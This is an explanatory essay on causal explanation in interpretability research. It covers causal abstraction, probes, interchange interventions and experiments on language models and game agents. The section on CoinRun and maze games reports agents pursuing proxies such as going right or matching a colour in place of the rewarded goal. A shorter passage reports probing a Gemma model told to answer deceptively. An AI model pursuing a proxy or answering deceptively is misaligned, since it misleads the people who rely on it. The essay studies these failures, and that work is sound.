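# Using causal models to explain what a learned system responds to

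## What it means to say that a system responds to something

Causal explanation of a learned system is an attempt to identify which features of the world or the input make a trained neural network behave as it does. An observer draws a guess as a small diagram of causes and effects, looks for states inside the network that could correspond to its parts, then changes both and compares the results. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. It relies on the phrase "the system responds to X", which people use loosely in everyday speech.

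A car park might use a camera and a neural network to control its entrance barrier. When a car pulls up, the camera turns the light reflected off it into an image, the network processes the image and enters some internal state, and the barrier lifts. Most people would say that the system responds to the car. It is just as true to say that it responds to the image or to the light, since the barrier may also lift for a life-size photograph of a car. "The system responds to the car" can therefore mean that the barrier depends on the internal state, the image, the light or the car itself. In ordinary use all of these dependences hold at once, and nobody could tell them apart by watching the barrier.

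A causal model distinguishes them. It is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. We can model the car park with five variables: Car (present or absent), Light, Image, State and Barrier (up or down). Light depends on Car and anything else in front of the lens, Image depends on Light, State on Image, and Barrier on State. To run the model, we set the starting values and compute the remaining variables in order.

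An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, and the variables that depend on it are then recomputed. If an engineer feeds the network a stored picture of a car while the entrance is empty, State and Barrier change accordingly, but Car stays "absent" because changing the network's input does not change whether a car is there. Observing a value, unlike setting it, can give evidence about its causes, so a guard who finds a picture of a car in the camera's log can infer that a car was there.

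Barrier depends counterfactually on Car if the barrier would have stayed down without the car. Philosophers have long tried to explain causation itself through conditionals of this form. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, associates this approach mainly with David Lewis's 1973 theory. To evaluate the conditional in a causal model, we set Car to "absent", leave everything that isn't downstream of Car unchanged, and run the model again. The result depends on the other conditions. If the photograph is in front of the lens, removing the car has no effect. Removing it also has no effect if the engineer holds Image fixed, because the car influences the barrier only through the image.

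### A network is already a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define causal models in essentially this way, and their definition applies to a neural network without changes. The variables are the activations, the numbers that the network's units take on while it processes an input. The rule for each unit typically multiplies earlier activations by learned weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A researcher intervenes by overwriting an activation partway through a run and computing the later layers with the new value. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the same formalism can also represent symbolic computations, so a person can use it to compare a hand-written algorithm with a trained network.

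Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network and can measure and set every number in it exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But nobody can tell from a list of several billion multiplications what the car-park network will do with a van in fog. To predict that, a person needs a small model with a few meaningful variables. This is the observer's model, and the person uses it to state a hypothesis about the system.

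Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a case small enough to check by hand. The task is to decide whether two pairs of items show the same relation, that is, whether both pairs match or both differ. Their network has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units and one output, thirteen variables in all. The observer's model has seven: the four items, whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two answers agree. Call the first two inputs x₁ and x₂. The first two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the items match, both units are zero; if they differ, exactly one is positive. So "the first pair matches" corresponds to those two units being equal. The observer can ignore the second row of hidden units, which has no counterpart in the model.

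### Readable, used, about

Suppose an observer suspects that an internal variable of the car-park network (a neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in the space of activations) stands for the presence of a car. This can mean that information about the car can be read from the variable, that the variable contributes to the barrier command, or that the variable is about the car. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

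The usual tool for reading is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from the network's activations. If the probe does no better than chance on fresh inputs, the property is not readable there in a form that this kind of probe can detect. High accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

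A probe can accurately read information present in a state without showing that the network uses that state. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a toy network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden layer holds three states, i + j, i + j + k and k, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0, so the output copies the middle state. Probes can read i + j and k without error, which would seem to confirm that the network first adds i and j and then adds k. But overwriting either of those states with any number leaves the output unchanged, so the network does not compute the sum that way. In general, we can refute a claim that a system uses a state by changing the state and finding that behaviour stays the same across the inputs the claim covers.

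A state can be readable and used without being about the car. It might register headlights, which arriving cars usually have on. If an unlit car doesn't change the state but a pair of lamps on a pole does, the claim that the state is about cars fails. Geiger, Harding and Icard add a condition from the philosophy of representation, which is that a state represents a property only if it can also misrepresent that property.

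Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often describe one kind of evidence in terms suited to another. They use a language model's refusals as an example. If a probe predicts from some layer whether the model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the layer changes the refusals, the researcher can claim that effect under the conditions tested. It remains open whether the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or whether the finding would hold for new prompts designed to get round refusals.

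### Whether probes find what drives behaviour

The adding network proves only that a network can have a readable state it doesn't use. Trained networks have such states too. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The researchers could read that bracket's position, the depth of nesting, and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure from the network's internal states. Deleting the directions that carried depth had almost no effect on accuracy, and neither did deleting only a few of the directions that carried distance. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy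 on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link. However, further interventions suggested that depth and distance help to compute where the attention goes. A deletion that changes nothing shows that the network can do without that state at that place, but the network may still use the information elsewhere.

Information that probes recover poorly can also affect a system's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts black shapes. In the middle layers, copying the state at one shape's location from a two-shape image into the run on a one-shape image changed the count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly from those same states. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the states no longer changed anything, so someone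 relying on probes alone would have picked the wrong layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers the network has already passed the count to the summary state from which it produces its answer.

In language models, much of the debate concerns directions in activation space. A probe reads a concept along one such direction, and researchers often reuse that direction for steering, which means adding it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this worked and one where it failed. In a small Gemma model, one direction both showed whether the model was about to wrap its output in formatting marks and, when added, removed the marks on every query. Steering failed for made-up entities. Asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model often invents one, although a probe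 separates invented names from real ones without error from the fifth layer on. The direction that detected invented names lay at about 83 degrees to the one that produced refusals, and adding a detection direction taken from the activations led to more fabrication. The paper also reports that the angle alone could not predict how steerable a behaviour is, so researchers have to add the direction and observe the effect.

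*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of a larger Gemma model told to answer deceptively. The researchers split the activations into many separate features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained for that purpose, and deleted features in groups. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped 13 to 27 percent of the True/False answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that only the probe was sensitive to flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12 percent of answers flipped for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only features. The probe-only features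 therefore affect the model's answers more than the first figures suggest, but a feature's weight in the probe is still a poor guide to its effect.

The most careful comparison so far explains part of the mismatch. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions for each concept:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two groups, for example true and false answers, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the formula returns the direction of Δμ itself. When λ is small, it tilts the direction away from whatever varies a lot for unrelated reasons, which makes it better for probing. Across three language models and two concepts, probing worked best at small λ and steering worked best nearer to Δμ. This order held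 in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. All directions were compared at an equal side effect on neutral text, so none could score better merely by being applied more strongly. The best probe steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as Δμ for truthfulness, but about as well for sentiment.

The formula also shows why a weak steering result does not refute the claim that a network uses a piece of information. If one coordinate of the state holds truth plus some drift, and a second holds only the drift, a good probe subtracts the second from the first. But the states for true and false answers differ only in the first coordinate, so half of a push along the probe's direction goes into drift. The network may still rely heavily on truth, even though pushing along the probe's direction is a poor way to change it.

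A system's response to a concept also depends on the context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) expresses the effect of a small push as a product of three factors: how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction, how open the current text is to the concept, and whether the push points towards the concept on this input. If any one is low, the effect mostly disappears. The directions to which the output is sensitive make up roughly one percent of the available dimensions and change from text to text, so an intervention's failure on one prompt is poor evidence that it will fail on another. Confining probes to these directions improved steering by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, with a 3 percent loss in detection.

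Probes are still useful for choosing which states to test. A large network has far too many states to test them all, so the researchers who developed the causal method have used probes to narrow the choice, as a Stanford AI Lab article on their work describes. An intervention is then needed to determine whether a chosen state affects the network's behavior.

### Where the method comes from

The underlying idea of causation is interventionist, meaning that X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the two best-known versions, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Between 2017 and 2019 several groups, among them Rubenstein and colleagues and then Beckers and Halpern, asked when a coarse causal model and a detailed one describe the same system. Their answers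 all require that an intervention on the coarse model should have the same effects as the matching intervention on the detailed one, a relation called causal abstraction.

Neural networks were an obvious place to try this approach because researchers can perform any intervention on them. In 2020 Geiger, Richardson and Potts applied an early version to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and Vig and colleagues used related interventions to trace which internal components carry an effect from input to output. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the adding network, developed the approach into a full procedure and tried it on two networks trained on logically intricate sentences. They found parts of their hypothesised causal structure in the network that reached 88 percent accuracy, but none of it in the one that reached 46 percent.

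The observer first writes down a causal model in enough detail to predict what each intervention will do. They then change the input to learn what the behaviour depends on, without looking inside the network. Next, they match variables in the model to internal states of the network and swap those states between inputs. If no single group of neurons matches a variable, they look for a representation of it spread over many neurons. They score how often the network's output agrees with the model's prediction, then check whether the agreement could have come about too easily.

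A hypothesis can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about what the network responds to. Suppose the observer's model has a variable called "car present", the matching state turns up in the network, and every swap moves the car park barrier as predicted. If every car in the test images had its headlights on, a network that responds only to headlights would have passed too, so the tests can't show whether the network tracks cars or only something that usually comes with them. Headlights would then be a proxy, something that usually accompanies the intended object. The network can respond to a proxy instead of the object, and the observer can confuse the two.

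## Writing the hypothesis as a causal model

"The barrier responds to cars" is too vague to test. To turn it into a causal model, an observer must decide which features of the scene to name, which steps to place between the scene and the barrier, what values each variable can take, how much detail to include, and which scenes the model covers. Each decision limits what the later tests can show.

### Choosing variables and their values

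An observer can find only the causes that their causal model has variables for. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) illustrates this with a model of a forest fire that has no variable for unattended campfires, so nobody using it can conclude that a campfire started the fire. Similarly, an observer whose model contains Car but not Headlights cannot discover that the barrier responds to headlights. They may see some predictions fail, but they could not use the model to explain why.

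The variables also determine which situations count as the same. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) describes the warmth of a room by the settings of two air conditioners at eight in the morning and a thermometer reading at noon. Two days with the same three numbers count as identical, even if the air moved differently. In the car park, "Car = present" covers both a white van in fog and a red hatchback at noon. If the network treats the two differently, the observer needs a finer variable to express the difference.

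Intermediate variables are the part of the hypothesis that the observer will later look for inside the network. They can matter even when they make no difference to the final result, as Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, show with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Either rock would shatter it, but Suzy's gets there before Billy's. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the simplest model has one rule:

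Shatters = max(SuzyThrows, BillyThrows)

The two throws play the same role here, so nothing in the model marks out Suzy's as the one that broke the bottle. A larger model adds whether each rock hits the bottle while it is still intact:

SuzyHits = SuzyThrows, BillyHits = min(BillyThrows, 1 − SuzyHits), Shatters = max(SuzyHits, BillyHits)

Both models give the same result for every combination of throws, but only the larger one contains the fact that Suzy's hit pre-empts Billy's.

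The range of values for each variable needs the same care. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a sergeant and a major giving orders to soldiers, who obey the higher-ranking major if the orders conflict. If each officer's variable can only be "march" or "no order", the orders never conflict, and the modeller cannot write the rule down. Adding a third value, "some other order", solves this. The right range also depends on what else is in the model. If a stuck door opens only to a hard push, two values for the push are enough, but if any push also sets off a burglar alarm, the model needs three: none, normal and hard.

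Two variables should not overlap logically. A model with one variable for saying hello and another for saying hello loudly would allow an impossible intervention, in which someone says hello loudly without saying hello. The values of a single variable must exclude one another, so a car and a proxy for it, such as headlights, need separate variables. An observer who defines one variable, "thing in front of the camera", with the values "car" and "headlights" cannot describe a car with its headlights on, or ask what happens when one is present without the other.

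### Choosing the level of detail and the inputs covered

A variable is too coarse if setting it has no definite effect. Total cholesterol is the standard example. As Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) explain, it combines LDL and HDL cholesterol, which affect heart disease in opposite directions, and studies of the total have reached conflicting results. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) treats this as a problem with the variable itself, because the effect of raising the total depends on which part rises. The car park would have the same problem if the barrier lifted for cars but not motorcycles and the observer's only variable was Vehicle.

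A more detailed model is not always better. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) shows the same objects as molecules, parts and wholes, and recommends that a study keep to one level. Mixing levels produces false arrows, such as one to a car from its wheels, which are part of the car and not a cause of it. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest continuing to add variables to see whether the causal verdict changes. If it keeps changing, no single version of the model is reliable, but if it settles, the smallest model that gives the settled verdict is enough. They suspect that extra variables change the verdict only when they create a new path, such as the one from SuzyHits to BillyHits.

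The observer also has to state which inputs the causal model covers. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied how Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, answers when told to say yes only if a price lies between two bounds. The study used only bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. The explanation therefore covers inputs that Alpaca mostly gets right, and may not extend to those it gets wrong.

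### Rivals and the inputs that separate them

A single hypothesis is hard to test well, because many others may predict the same behaviour. It helps to write the rivals down in the same variables. For the car park, the barrier might follow the intended object (Barrier = Car), a proxy (Barrier = Headlights) or a mixture of the two. All of these rules raise the barrier for a car with its headlights on and keep it down when the entrance is empty. They differ on two other scenes:

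| Rule for raising the barrier | Unlit car | Pair of lamps on a pole |
|---|---|---|
| Car | up | down |
| Headlights | down | up |
| Either one | up | up |
| Only both together | down | down |

The unlit car alone would eliminate two of the four rules, and so would the lamps alone, but together they leave only one. If the observer has neither scene and cannot create one, more footage will not help, and the claim that the barrier responds to cars rather than headlights is untestable.

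When the separating inputs aren't obvious, researchers can search for them. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes this for comparing vision networks as models of human recognition. Researchers look through a large image collection for pictures that two networks classify differently, or generate them by optimisation, then ask people what they see. They don't need to know the right answer while searching, because at least one network must be wrong wherever the two disagree. An image designed to fool one network is less useful, since it may fool the other in the same way.

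Some rival causal models give the same output for every input and differ only in their intermediate variables. To tell them apart, the observer needs to take an internal value from the system's run on one input and insert it into the run on another. Wu and colleagues wrote down four models of the price task, all of which solve it perfectly. One has a variable for whether the price is above the lower bound. Another has a variable for the midpoint of the two bounds and answers yes if the price's distance from that midpoint is at most half the distance between the bounds.

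Suppose the base question is whether 4 dollars lies between 2 and 6, and the source question is whether 8 dollars lies between 5 and 9. The answer to both is yes. Copying the value of "above the lower bound" from the source changes nothing, because it is true in both cases. Copying the midpoint replaces 4 with 7, which puts the base price 3 dollars from the midpoint when only 2 are allowed, so the predicted answer changes to no. In Alpaca, the two causal models that check bounds matched the network's answers after about 85 percent of swaps, which is as often as Alpaca gets the task right. The midpoint model and a fourth, which stores both bounds as one interval, peaked at about 72 percent. Random alignments scored about 50 percent for the bound-checking models and 60 percent for the other two, so the bound-checking models gained about 35 points over random alignments, and the other two gained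 at most about 12.

A language model given a list of who loves what can answer a question about what Tim loves. It might find the answer by Tim's position in the list, by Tim's name, or by a direct pointer to the answer word. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed inputs on which these three hypotheses each predict a different word. In their example, the base input pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. The source input pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is about Ann.

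The researchers then copied the model's internal state from the source run into the base run. If the state carries a position ("second"), the answer should become "jam". If it carries the name Ann, the answer should become "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the answer word, "pie". If the answer stays "tea", the state had no effect. "Pie" would also appear if the copied state already contained the finished answer, so the researchers needed a further experiment to rule that out.

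Earlier work on short lists had favoured position as the explanation. In longer lists, with twenty groups of three linked items instead of a few pairs, position dominated at the start and end but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle, where the name and the pointer mattered more. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms predicted the distribution over next words with 95 percent agreement. The combined model was a better hypothesis than any single mechanism, but tests on short lists alone would have given no reason to propose it.

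A network may also work differently on different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and compared hypotheses with one intermediate variable P, such as:

P = X + Y, Output = P + Z

P = X + Y + Z, Output = P

The first model describes a definite order of steps. The second fitted perfectly at every layer, but only because it puts the whole task into P and so specifies nothing about intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, and they measure the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs it explains without using the trivial model. In the middle layers no non-trivial model fitted all inputs, so they assigned different inputs to different models. On a second task, evaluating short logical formulas, single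 models explained at most half of the inputs without error, while one combination explained 75 percent and another 88 percent. These gains need some caution because the researchers judge each combination by the same scores the procedure uses to assign inputs. The procedure also doesn't show what the inputs assigned to one model have in common.

An observer can make a hypothesis untestable without noticing, for example by counting an action as "setting Headlights" only if its effects match those the model assigns to setting Headlights. Any action with other effects then counts as something else, so no experiment can refute the model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that under a circular reading of this kind, every causal model that fits the passive observations passes the test. The observer therefore has to specify the operation, such as switching off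 a car's lamps or overwriting a given group of neurons, before looking at its effects.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Inputs that always go together can defeat the formal definition of a good explanation too. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, gives an example with two very small models. The detailed one stands for the network. Its inputs are X₁ and X₂, its output is X₅, and every variable is 0 or 1:

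X₃ = X₁, X₄ = X₂, X₅ = X₃

The output depends on X₁ alone, since X₂ affects only X₄, which affects nothing else. The observer's model is a chain that starts from a single input, Y₁:

Y₂ = Y₁, Y₃ = Y₂

Now suppose the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The observer correctly matches Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to X₅, but matches Y₁ to X₂, the idle input.

The post targets a definition from *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, which puts into an equation the requirement that matching interventions have the same effects. For every intervention I under consideration,

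τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M\*_ω(I))

M is the network and M\* is the observer's model. Solve gives the values all variables take, ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the observer's model, and τ translates the resulting values. The two translations need not cover every state or intervention, so the observer has some choice about which to include.

The mismatched model meets this requirement. On input (0, 0), setting X₃ to 1 makes the output 1 and leaves X₂ at 0. This result translates to (0, 1, 1) for the three Y variables. In the observer's model, starting from Y₁ = 0 and setting Y₂ to 1 also gives (0, 1, 1). The other permitted combinations agree too. Yet anyone relying on this model would believe that X₂ drives the output. If the input (1, 0) ever occurred, they would predict 0, but the network would return 1.

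One commenter replied that anyone giving an explanation should state which inputs it covers, here "only where X₁ = X₂". Trained networks often rely on shortcuts that work on nearly all ordinary inputs and fail on contrived ones, and explaining the ordinary cases is still useful. The author agreed that the causal model's predictions are correct under this condition, but answered that this does not make it a good account of how the network produces its outputs. In the post, the author concludes that the problem has no easy fix and points to a fundamental limit of causal abstraction as a way to understand mechanisms.

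The author's answer is right for the question of what a system responds to. If X₁ is headlights and X₂ is cars, the condition becomes "only where every car has its headlights on". Under that condition, the observer can predict the barrier perfectly and still be wrong about what raises it. Stating the condition is still useful, because it shows a reader that nobody has tested cars and headlights separately. A definition that compares internal steps instead of outputs has the same problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's on a given distribution of data. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal in that distribution, the wrong model's intermediate values match too.

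The limit is less severe in practice than the post's conclusion suggests, since a researcher can usually change one input of a network and leave the other alone, even if that never happens naturally. In the example, changing only X₂ doesn't affect the output, which exposes the error. But no test can guarantee anything about inputs it doesn't include. Another commenter pointed out that for any model that passes on a finite list of inputs, someone can construct a second network that behaves the same on that list but differently on one further input. The author agreed and called for research into which assumptions would rule out such cases.

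### How much the observer has to choose

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the modeller chooses the variables, and the world then determines the equations relating them. After a car crash, for example, a traffic engineer may blame the road, an educator the driver's training, and a psychologist a recent break-up. Each has picked different variables, and each may be right about the effects of changing them. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, likewise call the choice of model ultimately subjective and dependent on its purpose. Interventions do not always settle which variables are right, and *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* cites a two-variable example by Eberhardt in which they leave the question open.

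One interpretability researcher criticizes the field on these grounds. Causal methods need well-defined variables to begin with, so they can't be used to supply or check the definitions. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they ask whether obesity causes death, because the answer depends on how a person gained or lost weight. The claim that part of a network makes a model "truthful" is also incomplete until someone specifies what counts as truthful and what change they have in mind. A precise intervention on a few neurons doesn't help if nobody has checked what those neurons represent.

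Researchers can follow the example of John Snow, who went door to door in 1854 to find out which company supplied each household's water before he drew conclusions about cholera. Today, they could describe each variable in ordinary language, have a language model apply the description to many texts, and have people check the results sample by sample. They should then publish the labelling procedure along with their code, so that others can dispute how the variables are defined.

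This is good advice. For the car park, it would mean checking that the pictures labelled "car present" contain cars and noting whether their headlights are on. But even if people agree completely on what "car" means, the network may respond to something else. The choice of variables is subjective, but once an observer has defined Car and Headlights, whether the unlit car raises the barrier is a matter of fact.

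Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to do without the observer's guess and learn the small model from the network's activations. They assume that neurons influence one another only through a few hidden factors. Neuron i then influences neuron j exactly when some factor k satisfies

Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1

where Q records which neurons feed each factor and R records which neurons each factor drives. They also assume that every factor has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor drives. Nobody needs to know in advance which neurons these are.

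If a system has this structure, the model over its factors is a causal abstraction of the model over its neurons. If researchers know which neurons influence which, the anchors make the division into factors unique apart from their order. Recovering those influences from data takes further statistical assumptions. The values of the factors are harder to recover. When each factor is a weighted sum of neurons, researchers can determine it up to a change of scale and zero point, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Without this restriction, any invertible relabelling of a factor's values fits equally well. Saulus and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently smooth rules, better scores on their training objective more tightly limit how far the learned model can depart from a true abstraction.

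In simulations where the right answer was known, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones if at least one of the two sets of rules was linear, and 0.63 if neither was. The researchers then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and used the method to find three factors. A natural way to do the task is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. On a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1, the factors averaged 0.72 with the concepts the researchers had expected and 0.07 with irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. One factor clearly followed divisibility by 2. The dependence was much weaker for divisibility by 3, at 0.32, which could mean that the method missed this concept or that the networks use another procedure that works for numbers below a million. The researchers did not test whether changing a factor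 would change a network's answers in the expected way.

With this method, an observer does not have to propose the whole diagram, which would be most valuable for a task such as protein folding, where nobody knows what the intermediate steps should be. But people still choose which neurons to record, which inputs to use, what form the rules may take and how many factors to look for, and the theory assumes that the number of factors is correct. They also have to name the factors the method finds. In the divisibility experiment, Saulus and colleagues could recognise the factor for even numbers because they had already listed "divisible by 2" as a candidate. If the method found a factor in the car-park network that was active whenever a car arrived, someone would still have to think of headlights as an alternative before checking whether "car" was the right name.

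## Changing the inputs and watching the behaviour

An observer who suspects that headlights rather than cars raise the barrier can drive an unlit car up to it. This way of testing a causal hypothesis takes the least effort because it needs no access to the inside of the network. It is easiest to apply in a video game, where researchers control everything the system encounters, and its best-known results come from small game-playing agents from 2022 and 2023.

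### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens actions that lead to reward. The agents received only the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that just went right got as much reward as one that went for the coin.

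The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned the reward in training.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so a raw count of coins collected is hard to interpret. The researchers worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so they may have responded weakly to it. Later tests suggest that any response was very small. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the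 coin invisible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, counted coins on 50,000 levels. A trained agent got 59.13 percent of them, and a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got 55.50 percent. The trained agent could also avoid monsters and lava, which may explain the whole gap. The invisible-coin test is better evidence because it changes only whether the agent can see the coin.

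The agents might also have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, because the coin had always been beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and in all 114 runs that reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. However, the network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was touching the wall, and across 950 images a visible coin made no clear difference to it. The two outputs thus followed different proxies despite being trained on the same rewards, so anyone asking what "the agent" responds to has to specify which output they mean.

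When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Aligned AI, used a proprietary algorithm and no new rewards. Their system searched levels with moved coins and produced two candidate goals, and a person chose between two pictures illustrating them. The retrained agent got 71.70 percent of the coins.

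Two percent is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define exactly when a level fails to separate a goal from a proxy. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and V(π; θ) is the reward it can expect on level θ. The level separates nothing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the goal:

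argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_goal(π; θ)

Training on a level that does not separate the proxy from the intended goal cannot penalise an agent for following the proxy. Suppose that total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1, and that a share α of training levels separates the two. An agent that follows the proxy does as well as possible on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each of these, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with an agent that follows the proxy.

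In experiments with three small maze games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued a proxy instead of the goal until about 10 percent of levels separated the two in two of the games, and about 1 percent in the third. The researchers also tried training methods that search for levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, all of these methods worked when 1 percent of levels separated goal from proxy. In a game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong. An observer could use the same kind of search to find test inputs, if the search can reach the right kind of level.

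### Colour, shape and the green channel

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the test objects. When the game shrank each image before passing it to the network, lines vanished about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used tiny mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They could then train more than 1,000 agents, mostly in groups of 100 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and its sequence of training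 levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels.

Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. This is probably because of how images store colour. The network receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow consists of red and green without blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red channel or the green one, and training does not favour either one. On a black background, a red line does not appear in the green channel, so an agent that relies on green will go to the yellow gem whatever its shape.

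To test this, the researchers offered 100 agents a red line and a green line. Roughly as many favoured red as green, and many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent favoured green over red accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it favoured the yellow gem over the red line, so the channel explains much of the preference for the gem but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The original hypothesis had variables for colour and shape, and neither was quite right.

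Of 512 agents trained from different random seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher who tested ten agents would almost certainly have missed it. A behavioural result therefore describes the network tested, and retraining by the same procedure with a new seed may produce a network that responds to something else.

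### When an outcome counts as intended

These experiments all rely on an informal idea of what an agent is "going for", which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn into a definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. By their definition, Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

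The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, which is a causal model with some variables marked as the agent's decisions and others as its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes that π produces in Y if some alternative satisfies

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y held at the values it has under π]

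and no smaller set would do. In other words, the alternative would be at least as good if it came with those outcomes for free. The smallest-set condition excludes side effects. If Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if she received only one of these benefits, she intends all three, but not the newsletter that comes with the donation. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in particular circumstances, so that an agent gets no credit for luck.

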